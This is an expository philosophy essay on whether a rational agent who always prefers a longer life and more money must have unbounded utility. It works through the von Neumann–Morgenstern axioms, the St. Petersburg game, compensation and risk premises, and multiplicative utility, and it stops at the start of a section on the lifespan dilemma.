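# Do preferences for longer life and more money force a rational agent to have unbounded utilities?

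## Preferences, utilities and what it means for utility to be bounded

Suppose an agent prefers more money to less, however long she lives, and a longer life to a shorter one, however much money she has. If she is rational, must she assign unbounded utility to at least one of these two goods?

The question belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses among options whose results may be uncertain. An agent's preference relation ranks outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, by which she would rather have. A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome to represent her preferences. Utility is bounded if it always stays between two fixed finite numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Whether an agent who always prefers a longer life and more money must have unbounded utilities depends on what the numbers measure. When she faces no risk, they measure only the order of her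 preferences.

### Utility with and without risk

If money is held constant, an agent who prefers longer lives ranks 2 years above 1, 3 years above 2, and so on without end. The function u(n) = n, where n is the number of years, represents this ranking because it gives a higher number to a longer life. So does v(n) = n/(n + 1), whose values start at 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 and keep rising. Although u eventually exceeds every finite number and v stays between 0 and 1, an agent with u and an agent with v would make the same choices among lifespans that are certain.

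Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function preserves its ordering of sure outcomes. Economists call utility ordinal when it conveys only this ordering. For example, the strictly increasing transformation x/(x + 1) turns u into v, and x/(1 − x) turns v back into u. So for an agent who has no best outcome, it makes no sense to ask whether ordinal utility is bounded, because both bounded and unbounded functions can represent the same preferences.

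This changes when the agent chooses between gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An agent who maximizes expected utility might have to choose between ten years of life for certain and a fair coin toss that gives her 1 year on tails and 100 years on heads. If her utilities are u(n) = n, she takes the toss, because its expected utility is 50.5 and that of the ten years is 10. If her utilities are v(n) = n/(n + 1), she takes the ten years, because their utility is about 0.909 and the expected utility of the toss is about 0.745. With v, a longer life on heads would not change her choice, because its utility would still be below 1, which keeps the expected utility of the toss below 0.75. With u, she takes the toss whenever heads gives her more than 19 years.

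Over gambles, then, u and v describe two different people. All that remains arbitrary is the zero point and the unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. An agent who maximizes the expectation of u also maximizes the expectation of au + b, for any positive number a and any number b, and only functions of this form represent her preferences over gambles by their expectations. Stretching and shifting cannot turn a bounded function into an unbounded one. Economists call utility of this kind cardinal, and for cardinal utility boundedness is a fact about the agent. (Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns utilities to propositions, can leave more than the zero point and the unit open.)

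Some of the founders of the modern theory thought that cardinal utility had no meaning apart from preferences between gambles. As *Expected utility* (2002) recounts, Kenneth Arrow in 1951 called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing utility for gambles with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. On their view, a person who reports that her thousandth year would please her as much as her first has revealed nothing about whether her utility is bounded, because that depends on which gambles she accepts.

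### Unbounded, infinite, and capped utility

An agent can have unbounded utilities without assigning infinite utility to any outcome. If u(n) = n, every lifespan has a finite utility, since it lasts a finite number of years, but no finite number is greater than all of these utilities. An outcome with infinite utility would be so good that any chance of it, however small, would be worth more than any finite number of years.

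Utility can reach its bound or only approach it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a lover of chocolate ice cream who gets one unit of utility from each tablespoon until he has eaten a pint, or 32 tablespoons, and cannot enjoy any more after that. His utility reaches its bound at 32, so he is indifferent between one pint and ten. An agent who always wants more cannot have a utility function like his, because she would stop preferring more to less once she reached the bound. But her utility can still be bounded if, for example, she values n years of life at v(n) = n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Every extra year then raises her utility, by ever smaller amounts.

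Shrinking increments do not guarantee a bound, though. The natural logarithm also rises by less with each added unit, but every doubling of the quantity adds the same amount, ln 2 or about 0.69, so with enough doublings it eventually exceeds any finite number. It also falls without limit as the quantity shrinks towards zero. The always-more preference and most of the dispute over it concern the upper end of the scale.

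### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

So far the agent has maximized expected utility by assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that one can derive this from conditions on her preferences. Such a proof is a representation theorem. In its basic form it concerns gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
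- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C, with the right probability for each, is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

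An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if she were maximizing the expectation of some utility function, which is unique up to its zero point and unit.

Continuity makes utilities measurable. We can assign utility 0 to a life of 1 year and utility 1 to a life of 2 years. We can then find the utility of a longer life of N years from the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between 2 years for certain and a gamble that gives her N years with probability p and 1 year otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is p times the utility of N years, and it must equal 1, so the utility of N years is 1/p. Her utility for years is therefore unbounded above if and only if p approaches zero as N grows. For the agent with u(n) = n, p is 1/(N − 1), which approaches zero. For the agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1), p never falls below one third, so she will not give up her second year for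 a smaller chance of a longer life, however long that life is.

Both agents satisfy the axioms, because any agent who assigns finite numbers to outcomes and ranks finite gambles by the expectation of those numbers does so, whether or not the numbers are bounded. Her ranking is complete and transitive because the order of the real numbers is. It is continuous because, when B ranks between A and C, the expectation of a mixture of A and C varies continuously with the probability of A, and so equals the value of B at some probability. It satisfies independence because adding the same term to both sides of a comparison does not change the comparison.

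The continuity axiom rules out outcomes of infinite utility, but it does not force utility to be bounded. A newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* argues that it does, using three prizes: one dollar, two dollars, and something of infinite utility. No mixture of the one dollar and the infinite prize is exactly as good as two dollars, since any positive chance of the infinite prize makes the mixture better and a zero chance makes it worse. This does violate continuity, but only because one prize has infinite utility. Utilities can all be finite and still have no upper bound. With u(n) = n, ten years is exactly as good as a gamble that gives 100 years with probability 1/11 and 1 year otherwise, and a suitable probability exists for any other three lifespans. Stronger axioms, which also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, do exclude unbounded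 utility, but for a different reason.

### The St. Petersburg game

The best-known gamble with infinitely many outcomes is older than any of these axioms. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version with a die to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the analysis that made it famous, in Latin, in the proceedings of the St. Petersburg Academy for 1738. Louise Sommer's English translation is Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*.

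Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two ducats if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Heads comes first on toss n with probability 1/2^n, and the prize is then 2^(n−1) ducats, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected payment:

1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/8 · 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … = ∞

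If Paul valued gambles by their expected payout in money, he would refuse to sell his place in the game at any finite price. Yet he has a three in four chance of receiving no more than two ducats, and Nicolaus thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell for twenty.

Cramer first supposed that sums above 2^24 ducats, roughly 17 million, give no more pleasure than 2^24 ducats, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. Utility again reaches its bound, so this assumption cannot describe an agent who always prefers more money. Cramer conceded that it was not quite true to life, since 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, and he offered the square root of the sum as an alternative measure. On that measure the game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

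Daniel Bernoulli took the utility of a small gain to be inversely proportional to the fortune a person already has, so an extra ducat adds half as much utility for someone twice as rich. Adding up these increments makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For a player with no other money, the expected utility of the game is then (ln 2) · (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …). The series sums to 1, so the expected utility is ln 2, the utility of two ducats, and the game is worth exactly that much to her. Bernoulli calculated that it is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, about four to someone who owns a hundred, and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

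Logarithmic utility gives this game a finite expected utility because the prizes only double. If the prize on toss n were instead e^(2^n) ducats, its logarithm would be 2^n, and multiplying that by the probability 1/2^n would give 1 for every toss. The table gives the first five tosses of both games for a player with no other money.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Original prize (ducats) | Adds to expected log utility | Faster prize, e^(2^n) (ducats) | Adds to expected log utility |
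|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | about 7.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.173 | about 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.173 | about 2,981 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 0.130 | about 8.9 million | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 0.087 | about 79 trillion | 1 |
| All tosses | 1 | | 0.693 | | infinite |

The mathematician Karl Menger published this objection in 1934, in an essay he had essentially completed by 1923. An English version is Menger (1979), *The role of uncertainty in economics*. The objection applies to any utility function for money that is unbounded above, not only the logarithm. If utility is unbounded above, then for every n there is some sum of money whose utility is at least 2^n, and a game that pays this sum on toss n has infinite expected utility. If utility never exceeds some number B, the expected utility of a game cannot exceed B, whatever the prizes. Menger concluded that utility must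 be bounded above, since otherwise someone can always design a game for which the agent would give up far more than any sane person would.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, rejects this inference. Peters grants that the sum diverges but denies that the player would pay any price, however high. The logarithm of her remaining wealth falls without limit as the price approaches her whole fortune, and on Bernoulli's own criterion she would never pay all of it. Peters also notes that in Menger's version, where the prizes scale with the player's fortune, the smallest prize is more than six times what she already owns, so she could safely stake everything. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger made no error, and Andreozzi (2021), in *Ergodicity in Economics*, finds Peters's later attack on bounded utility unconvincing.

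Peters is right that the player refuses at some price, but this does little to defend logarithmic utility. In the game in the table, where the prizes do not depend on her wealth, a player with a million ducats has infinite expected utility from playing as long as she keeps one ducat. She will therefore pay 999,999 ducats for a ticket, even though she has a 7/8 probability of ending up with fewer than 3,000.

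For an agent whose utility for n years of life is u(n) = n, less extravagant prizes are enough to make a gamble's expected utility infinite. Suppose a game pays 2^k years of life if a coin first lands heads on toss k. She would give up a guaranteed million years to play, although half the time she would then live for only two. An agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1) also always prefers more years to fewer, but her expected utility from the game is about 0.764, so she would trade it for a guaranteed three and a half years.

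## The argument from trading years against money

The agents with u(n) = n and v(n) = n/(n + 1) both want ever longer lives and differ only in their choices between gambles. Someone who cares about money as well as years may also have to trade some of one for more of the other. According to one argument, these trades commit her to unbounded utility. If extra years can always make up for losing a given sum of money, then there seems to be no limit to how much good extra years can do her, and so no bound on her utility for years.

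### Methuselah and the dollar

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) give a closely related argument in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They want decision theory to allow unbounded utilities, and they imagine a man named Methuselah. For any probability p above zero, there is some number n such that he would rather have a chance p of n extra years of life than $1 for certain. They find his beliefs and preferences perfectly coherent and show that his utilities must be unbounded.

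In the proof, n extra years add U(n) to Methuselah's utility and a dollar adds U(dollar). For every probability p above zero, there is an n such that p · U(n) is greater than U(dollar), so U(n) is greater than U(dollar)/p. As p approaches zero, U(dollar)/p grows past every finite number, so U(n) is unbounded. For instance, if a dollar adds one unit, he will take a one-in-a-million chance of extra years over the dollar only if those years would add more than a million units.

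Arntzenius and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that years and dollars each add a fixed amount of utility. The proof works without this assumption. If Methuselah can expect l years and m dollars as things stand, his preference is

p · u(l + n, m) + (1 − p) · u(l, m) > u(l, m + 1),

and rearranging gives

u(l + n, m) − u(l, m) > [u(l, m + 1) − u(l, m)] / p.

The expression in square brackets is what one more dollar would add to his present prospects. It is a fixed positive number, however years and money interact elsewhere. The proof does require Methuselah's degrees of belief to match the objective chances, a rule that philosophers call the Principal Principle. Otherwise he might take the gamble only because he overestimates a one-in-a-million chance.

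Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough years. This preference is much stronger than wanting a longer life. As long as a dollar is worth something to him, he has it exactly when his utility for years is unbounded above, since with bounded utility he would turn down a small enough chance of any number of extra years. Anyone who doubts that a rational agent can have unbounded utilities will therefore also doubt that Methuselah is rational.

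Arntzenius and colleagues also don't think that everyone who wants to live longer is like him. Elsewhere in the paper, they imagine God letting a person choose any finite lifespan. If her utility rises with lifespan towards a bound, she can get close to that bound by naming a very large number. If her utility is linear in lifespan, even this vague advice doesn't help her, because whatever number she names, a larger one could have given her any amount of extra utility. They treat both kinds of person as possible.

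One can reconstruct an argument that appears to assume less. It relies only on which combinations of years and money the agent prefers when she is certain to get them, not on how small a chance of a longer life she would accept.

### What the always-more preference leaves open

The always-more preference by itself is too weak for this purpose. Suppose an agent's utility for n years of life and m dollars is

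u(n, m) = 1 − exp(−(n/50 + m/1,000,000)),

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. More years or more dollars make the exponent more negative, so the exponential term shrinks and u rises. Fifty years with no money have a utility of 0.632, and fifty years with a million dollars have a utility of 0.865. A hundred years with a million dollars bring it to 0.950. However much she has, she would always rather have another year and another dollar, but her utility never reaches 1.

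If she ranks gambles by the expectation of u, she also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An argument for unbounded utility therefore needs a premise about how much she wants more years and more money.

### The compensation premise

The compensation premise is that, for a given agent, years always make up for money, or money always makes up for years, or both. Years always make up for money if, however many years and dollars she starts with, for any extra sum there is some number of extra years that she would prefer. In symbols, for every n, m and c there is a k such that she prefers n + k years with m dollars to n years with m + c dollars. Money always makes up for years if, however many years and dollars she starts with, for any number of extra years there is some extra sum that she would prefer.

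The word "always" is essential because it requires the same good to compensate at every starting point. Without it, the premise would require only that, at each starting point, either some number of years makes up for a million dollars or some sum makes up for ten years. Anyone who always wants more already meets this weaker condition. If she failed to meet it at some starting point, she would like eleven extra years no better than the million, and the million no better than ten extra years. By transitivity, she would like eleven extra years no better than ten, so she would not always want more.

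Whether it leads to unbounded utility depends on how the utilities of the two goods combine. The simplest possibility is additive utility, which is the sum of one term for years and one for money:

u(n, m) = f(n) + g(m).

With additive utility, the first million dollars add the same amount, a, to every life. If years always make up for money, then for any lifespan n there is a longer one, n₁, with f(n₁) > f(n) + a. The premise applies again at n₁, so there is a still longer lifespan n₂ with f(n₂) > f(n) + 2a. After j such steps, the agent's utility for years has risen by more than j · a. Since j can be as large as we like, f is unbounded. The same argument with the two goods swapped shows that g is unbounded if money always makes up for years.

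The proof also works in reverse. If f is bounded above, then f(n) eventually comes within a of its least upper bound. From that lifespan on, no number of extra years can add as much utility as the first million dollars.

For example, suppose that f(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/50) and g(m) = m/(m + 1,000,000). Both terms always rise but never reach 1. The first million dollars add exactly 1/2. At 50 years, f is already 1/2, so all further years together add less than 1/2. The table shows how many extra years this agent would need in place of her first million.

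| Lifespan to start with | Most that further years could add | Extra years that outweigh the first million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.758 | 78 |
| 30 years | 0.660 | 103 |
| 40 years | 0.574 | 148 |
| 49 years | 0.507 | 310 |
| 50 years | 0.500 | no number is enough |

If she has 49 years of life, she would still exchange the million dollars for another 310 years, but if she has 50, she would refuse to exchange it even for another billion years. Money does not always make up for years either. If she has 50 years and $145 million, no further sum is worth as much to her as a 51st year. She violates both halves of the compensation premise, although she always prefers more of each good.

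The argument concludes only that some good has unbounded utility, because the premise is true if years can always make up for money or if money can always make up for years. The good that compensates is the one with unbounded utility. Suppose that f(n) = n/50 and g(m) = m/(m + 1,000,000). Fifty extra years add 1 to her utility and no sum of money adds as much, so years always make up for money. Her utility is unbounded in years and bounded in money. If instead f(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/50) and g(m) = m/1,000,000, then a further million dollars outweigh any number of extra years, and her utility is unbounded in money and bounded in years.

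### Testing for additive utility

Without additivity, compensation does not force utilities to be unbounded. The agent with the exponential utility function prefers k extra years to c extra dollars whenever k/50 is greater than c/1,000,000, so a year is worth $20,000 to her no matter how long she lives or how rich she is. Enough of either good can always make up for a loss of the other, yet her utility never reaches 1.

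She ranks sure outcomes exactly as an agent with the additive, unbounded utility function n/50 + m/1,000,000 does. No premise about sure trades could therefore distinguish the two agents, just as none could distinguish u(n) = n from v(n) = n/(n + 1). The information about risk has to come from the assumption of additivity, so the conclusion depends on that assumption.

Decision analysts, who help people make choices with several objectives, test for additivity by offering gambles. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, sets out the test that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa give in their textbook on the subject. Imagine two tosses of a fair coin:

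- The both-or-neither toss gives 100 years and a million dollars on heads, and 50 years and no money on tails.
- The one-or-the-other toss gives 100 years and no money on heads, and 50 years and a million dollars on tails.

Each toss offers an even chance of the longer life and an even chance of the million. The tosses differ only in whether the two prizes come together. If an agent is indifferent between them, and between every other pair built the same way, then years and money are additively independent for her, a condition that holds if and only if her utility is additive.

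The agent with the exponential utility function fails the test because her expected utility is 0.791 from the both-or-neither toss and 0.865 from the one-or-the-other toss. She treats the goods as substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less important to her. Someone who wants money mainly to enjoy a long life would treat the goods as complements and choose the both-or-neither toss.

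The argument still works if money and years of life are complements. Suppose an agent never prefers a coin toss between extra years and a million dollars to a coin toss between both and neither. Then a million dollars adds at least as much utility to a longer life as to a shorter one. Each step of the proof therefore raises her utility by a or more, and the conclusion still follows. This condition is weaker than additivity and doesn't require a formula for u.

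The proof fails when the value of a given sum approaches zero as life gets longer. For the agent with the exponential utility function, the first million dollars adds 0.233 to the utility of a 50-year life, 0.086 to that of a 100-year life, and about 0.00003 to that of a 500-year life. Enough extra years can always make up for going without the million, because the million adds less utility the longer she lives.

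### Multiplicative utility

Utility independence is a weaker condition than additive independence and allows limited interaction between years and money. Years are utility independent of money if the agent ranks gambles over years the same way whatever fixed amount of money she has. If money is also utility independent of years, the two are mutually utility independent. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, which introduced the concept, treats additive utility as a special case. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which utility for any number of goods is either additive or multiplicative.

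For years and money, mutual utility independence implies that

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)

or, if K = 0, that utility is additive. Here u₁ is the utility of years when money is at some starting level, and u₂ is the utility of money when lifespan is at some starting level. Both are zero at the start. The weights k₁ and k₂ are positive, and K measures the interaction between the goods. Multiplying out the brackets shows what it does:

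u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

The last term adds utility for having both goods if K is positive, which makes them complements, and subtracts utility if K is negative, which makes them substitutes.

Suppose first that K is zero or positive and that years always make up for money. Write A(n) for k₁u₁(n), the utility of n years with money at its starting level, and B for k₂u₂(c), the utility of a sum c with lifespan at its starting level. From any lifespan n there must be a longer one, n′, such that

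A(n′) > A(n) + B + K · A(n) · B.

The last term is never negative, so each such step adds more than B, and utility is unbounded. When K is positive, utility grows geometrically, because each step multiplies 1 + K · A by more than 1 + K · B. The same proof works with the two goods swapped.

When K is negative, always wanting more of both goods instead forces the agent's utility to be bounded above. The terms that involve money add up to k₂u₂(1 + Kk₁u₁). If she wants more money at every lifespan, this sum must always rise with u₂, so 1 + Kk₁u₁ must be positive at every lifespan. Since she also wants more years at every level of money, 1 + Kk₂u₂ must be positive too. The product of these two factors is 1 + Ku, so 1 + Ku is positive. Because K is negative, u must be less than −1/K.

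The exponential example has K = −1. Its formula amounts to

1 − u = exp(−n/50) · exp(−m/1,000,000),

so k₁u₁ is 1 − exp(−n/50), k₂u₂ is 1 − exp(−m/1,000,000), and the bound −1/K is 1. It satisfies the compensation premise because 1 + Kk₁u₁, which is exp(−n/50), falls all the way to zero as life gets longer. If it levelled off at some positive number, then at long enough lifespans years would no longer make up for money.

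| K | Preferred toss | If she always wants more | If she also satisfies the compensation premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Both or neither | Utility may or may not be bounded | Utility is unbounded |
| Zero | Indifferent | Utility may or may not be bounded | Utility is unbounded |
| Negative | One or the other | Utility is bounded above | Utility is still bounded above |

The last row depends on mutual utility independence. *Double-Exponential Utility Functions* covers a broader class of utility functions, those of the form φ(v + w), where v depends on one good, w on the other, and φ is an increasing function. If the goods are mutually utility independent, φ must be linear or exponential, but otherwise it can take other shapes. Suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of 1 + n/50 + m/1,000,000. Like the agent with the exponential function, she prefers the one-or-the-other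 toss and would exchange a year for $20,000 however many years and dollars she has. But her utility is unbounded, because the logarithm has no upper limit.

### Whether money matters more in a longer life

The argument is therefore in better shape if years and money are complements. Health economists have a practical interest in whether they are, because they want to know how much people would pay to live longer. Hammitt (2013), in *Admissible utility functions for health, longevity, and wealth*, assumes that a person's preferences among gambles over health and longevity do not depend on her wealth. If we hold health constant, her utility for a lifespan t and wealth w must then have the form

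U(t, w) = Y(t) · a(w) + b(w),

where Y(t) measures longevity and a(w) is positive. Hammitt sets Y to zero for immediate death, so b(w) is the utility of the money that she would leave to her heirs.

This utility is additive only if a(w) is the same for all levels of wealth. An extra dollar would then be worth as much to her if she died immediately as if she lived for another fifty years. Hammitt makes the usual assumption in this literature that money is worth more to the living than to the dead, so a(w) rises with wealth and an extra dollar adds more utility the higher Y is. Hammitt cites some empirical support for this but calls it limited. Lichtendahl and Bodily (2012), in *Multiplicative Utilities for Health and Consumption*, also prefer multiplicative forms and claim that these have many advantages over the leading additive form.

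If Hammitt is right, utility is not additive, but the departure from additivity helps the argument. Suppose that enough extra years always make up for losing a sum c. Then for any lifespan t there is a longer one, t′, such that Y(t′) · a(w) is greater than Y(t) · a(w + c). This leaves aside any value c would have as a bequest, which could only make t′ longer. So Y(t′) is more than a(w + c)/a(w) times Y(t). This factor is greater than 1 and does not depend on t, so repeating the step makes Y grow without bound. If enough extra money always makes up for lost years, then a(w) or b(w) must be unbounded instead.

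Hammitt also finds it implausible that anyone would exchange money for years at a constant rate, as the agent with the exponential utility function does. She would sell a year for $20,000 whether she was destitute or a billionaire. But a counterexample only has to be coherent, and one can replace her constant rate with a more realistic one. If an unbounded utility function satisfies the compensation premise, starts at zero and has a plausible rate of exchange, replacing each value x with x/(x + 1) gives a function that ranks sure outcomes in the same way and stays below 1. However, an agent with this new function will treat years and money as substitutes somewhere on the scale, so she cannot fit Hammitt's model everywhere.

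The compensation premise is less secure in this literature than the claim that years and money are complements. Analysts who compare medical treatments usually count quality-adjusted life years, which are years weighted by health, and discount future ones at a constant rate r. Hammitt notes that this amounts to valuing x years at (1 − exp(−rx))/r, which never exceeds 1/r. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless life would be worth 33.3 discounted years, and its first 50 years would be worth 25.9. Extending a 50-year life by any number of years would therefore multiply Y by less than 1.29. For someone who does not care about bequests, a sum that raises a(w) by 30 percent would be worth more than any such extension. In this model, extra years cannot always make up for less money, while extra money can always make up for fewer years, but only if a(w) is unbounded.

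### An agent who would give up no year for any sum

Some people might refuse all these trades. An agent who gives years absolute priority over money prefers the longer of any two lives, however poor it is, and considers money only when the lives are equally long. Philosophers call this priority lexical, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second.

She satisfies the compensation premise because one extra year outweighs any sum of money, although no sum makes up for a lost year. If lifespans come in whole years and her utility is additive, each year must add at least as much utility as any sum of money could, so her utility for years is unbounded. One such utility function is n + m/(m + 1,000,000), where n is her years of life and m is her money.

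Without additivity, even absolute priority is compatible with bounded utility. Consider

u(n, m) = 1 − 2^(−n) + 2^(−(n+1)) · m/(m + 1,000,000).

One year with no money has a utility of 1/2. Adding money raises the utility towards 3/4, the utility of two years with no money, but never reaches it. Likewise, two years with any amount of money have a utility below 7/8, the utility of three years with no money, and the same holds for each further year. Each extra year without money adds half as much utility as the year before, so utility always stays below 1.

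If lifespan can vary continuously, no utility function, bounded or unbounded, can represent absolute priority. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, credits the argument to the economist Gérard Debreu. For each lifespan x, living for x with a dollar would need a higher utility than living for x with nothing, which leaves an interval of numbers between the two utilities. The intervals for different lifespans could not overlap, because a longer life would always rank above a shorter one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as lifespans. But the fractions are countable, meaning they can be put in a numbered list, and no such list can include every lifespan in a continuous range.

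The two utility functions for whole years give years absolute priority over money only when the outcomes are certain. An agent with the function n + m/(m + 1,000,000) would accept a 1 percent risk of losing a year for her first million dollars, since the money adds 0.5 to her expected utility and the risk subtracts 0.01. If she refused to take any risk of losing a year, however small, for any sum, she would violate the continuity axiom. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* offers a theory for such preferences, in which a person can prefer a long and happy life infinitely to a sum of money. Her utility for that life would then be infinite, not merely unbounded.

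Adler rejects absolute priority as an account of well-being, arguing that any plausible account must allow some trade-offs between the length of a life and what it contains. One principle Adler proposes instead is that, for any life and any greater length, some life of that greater length is exactly as good. This means a longer life can always be bad enough to be no better than a given shorter one.

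This principle is weaker than the compensation premise. Adler describes a case in which a life of any given length can be arbitrarily bad, but there is a limit to how good it can be. The principle then holds, even though some long lives are better than every life of a certain shorter length, however rich. So one can reject absolute priority without accepting that money can always make up for lost years.

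Adler also assumes that a long enough series of equal improvements would exceed any difference in well-being. This is an Archimedean principle, named after the similar property of lengths that enough copies of a short stick will outreach a long one. Agents with bounded utility satisfy it as well. If an agent's utility stays between 0 and 1, she can make at most ten improvements of 0.1 each, and no infinite series of equal improvements exists that could violate the principle. The compensation premise is stronger because it guarantees that another improvement is always available.

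### Whether rationality requires compensation

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require neither compensation nor additivity. The agent in the table of extra years obeys all four axioms and has additive utility, but violates the compensation premise. The agent with the exponential function also obeys the axioms and satisfies the compensation premise, but its utility is not additive.

Even if rationality requires more than the axioms do, as a defender of the argument could claim, additivity is a poor candidate for the extra requirement. Someone who thinks that money is more useful in a long life, or less, will care which toss she gets, and it would be odd to call her irrational for that. The weaker condition, that a sum of money never loses value as life gets longer, also seems to be a matter of taste.

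The compensation premise has more intuitive appeal. It can seem perverse to prefer 50 years with a million dollars to a billion years with nothing, as the agent in the table does. But part of the oddity comes from the example, because a billion years without money might be miserable. Adler denies that a longer life is always better, since the added time could consist of pain, and Hammitt allows that people who are poor enough might not want to live longer. When we assume the always-more preference, we set these cases aside and treat every extra year as welcome. It is then hard to keep in mind how good a billion penniless years are supposed to be.

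The same agent seems much less strange if she starts with ten million dollars. An eleventh million then adds only 1/132, or about 0.0076, to her utility, and with a lifespan of 80 years she would give it up for two more years of life. Some extension would make up for losing the million until her lifespan reaches 353 years. From then on, the money outweighs every possible extension. Her trades in an ordinary lifetime would not show that she violates the premise, and ours would not show it if we did.

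## The argument from risking death for a longer life

The compensation premise concerns only outcomes that are certain, so whether it leads to unbounded utility depends on how years and money combine. A premise about risk avoids this problem. Suppose an agent is sure to live for another 80 years, and a doctor offers her a treatment that has a 1 percent chance of killing her immediately and otherwise lengthens her life. She might refuse it for an extra week but accept it for an extra century. The risk premise is that for any lifespan, there is a longer one for which she would accept an added 1 percent chance of immediate death.

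### From small risks to unbounded utility

We can hold the agent's money constant and set the utility of immediate death at 0. If she would rather live for n years than die now, u(n) is positive. By the risk premise, there is a longer lifespan n₁ such that

0.99 · u(n₁) > u(n),

so u(n₁) is greater than u(n)/0.99, or about 1.01 times u(n). The premise applies again at n₁, so there is a still longer lifespan n₂ with a utility greater than u(n)/0.99². After k steps, her utility has grown by a factor of more than 1/0.99^k. It doubles within 69 steps and doubles again within the next 69, so it eventually passes every finite number.

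Only years vary in this proof, so it doesn't matter whether utility is additive. The agent with the exponential utility function satisfies the compensation premise, but her utility is bounded, so she must violate the risk premise. The proof also works for money if lifespan is held constant. Someone who would always accept a 1 percent chance of death for a large enough sum, however rich she already was, would have unbounded utility for money. Far fewer people would say they have that preference.

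The small risks accumulate. If the agent prefers a 99 percent chance of n₂ years to n₁ years for certain, then by the independence axiom she also prefers a 98.01 percent chance of n₂ years to a 99 percent chance of n₁ years. She prefers that 99 percent chance to her original n years, so by transitivity she would give up the n years for the 98.01 percent chance. After 1,000 such exchanges, she prefers about a 0.004 percent chance, or 1 in 23,000, of n₁₀₀₀ years to n years for certain.

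The premise would be much weaker if the risk could shrink as life got longer. Anyone who always prefers a longer life will accept a small enough risk to get one. Suppose she accepts a risk of 1 percent for the first extension, 0.5 percent for the second, 0.25 percent for the third, and so on. However many extensions she accepts, her chance of surviving them all stays above 98 percent, and these choices only require her utility to rise by about 2 percent in total. For the argument to work, the risk therefore has to stay the same at every step, but it can be as small as we like. With a risk of one in a million, utility doubles within about 693,000 steps, compared with 69 steps for a risk of 1 percent.

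The proof also requires death to have a finite utility. An agent with logarithmic utility for years has unbounded utility, but she would refuse any risk of immediate death, whatever she stood to gain, because the logarithm falls without limit as the number of years approaches zero. This violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between death and a longer life would be exactly as good as the life she has. If death has a finite utility, the proof works in reverse too. When an agent's utility for years is unbounded above, then for any n some longer life has a utility greater than u(n)/0.99.

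### A preference test for unbounded utility

For an agent who obeys the axioms, the moderate-sounding risk premise is equivalent to a preference that sounds far from moderate. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) states the hypothesis of unbounded utility as the claim that, for every probability, however small, there is some outcome so important that it is worth sacrificing one's life for that probability of bringing it about.

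We can apply this test to an agent who is sure to live for 50 years. She would exchange them for a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life, and immediate death otherwise, if the longer life had more than a million times the utility of 50 years. If her utility for years is unbounded above, there is such a life, and there is another for which she would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance. If her utility never exceeds some number B, she will refuse whenever the chance is smaller than u(50)/B. For the agent with the exponential function, u(50) is 0.632 and B is 1, so she will not exchange her 50 years for anything less than a 63.2 percent chance of a longer life.

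Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough years, also passes this test. A dollar and the rest of his life both have finite utility for him, so if a one-in-a-million chance of some extension is worth a dollar to him, the same chance of a much longer extension is worth his life. His preference seems harmless only because the example puts just a dollar at stake.

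Goodsell defends unbounded utility but admits that the test can make it look implausible. Suppose humanity is certain to flourish. If utility is unbounded, then for any positive probability, however small, there is an outcome so good that we should give up that certainty for a gamble that yields the outcome with that probability and otherwise has an asteroid wipe everyone out.

### The lifespan dilemma

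The computer engineer Wei Dai used this consequence to argue against unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that an agent with unbounded utility for years would trade an 80 percent chance of a very long life for a chance, too small to write out in full, of a longer one. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that a series of attractive steps leads to the same trade, and turned them into a story in *The Lifespan Dilemma*.

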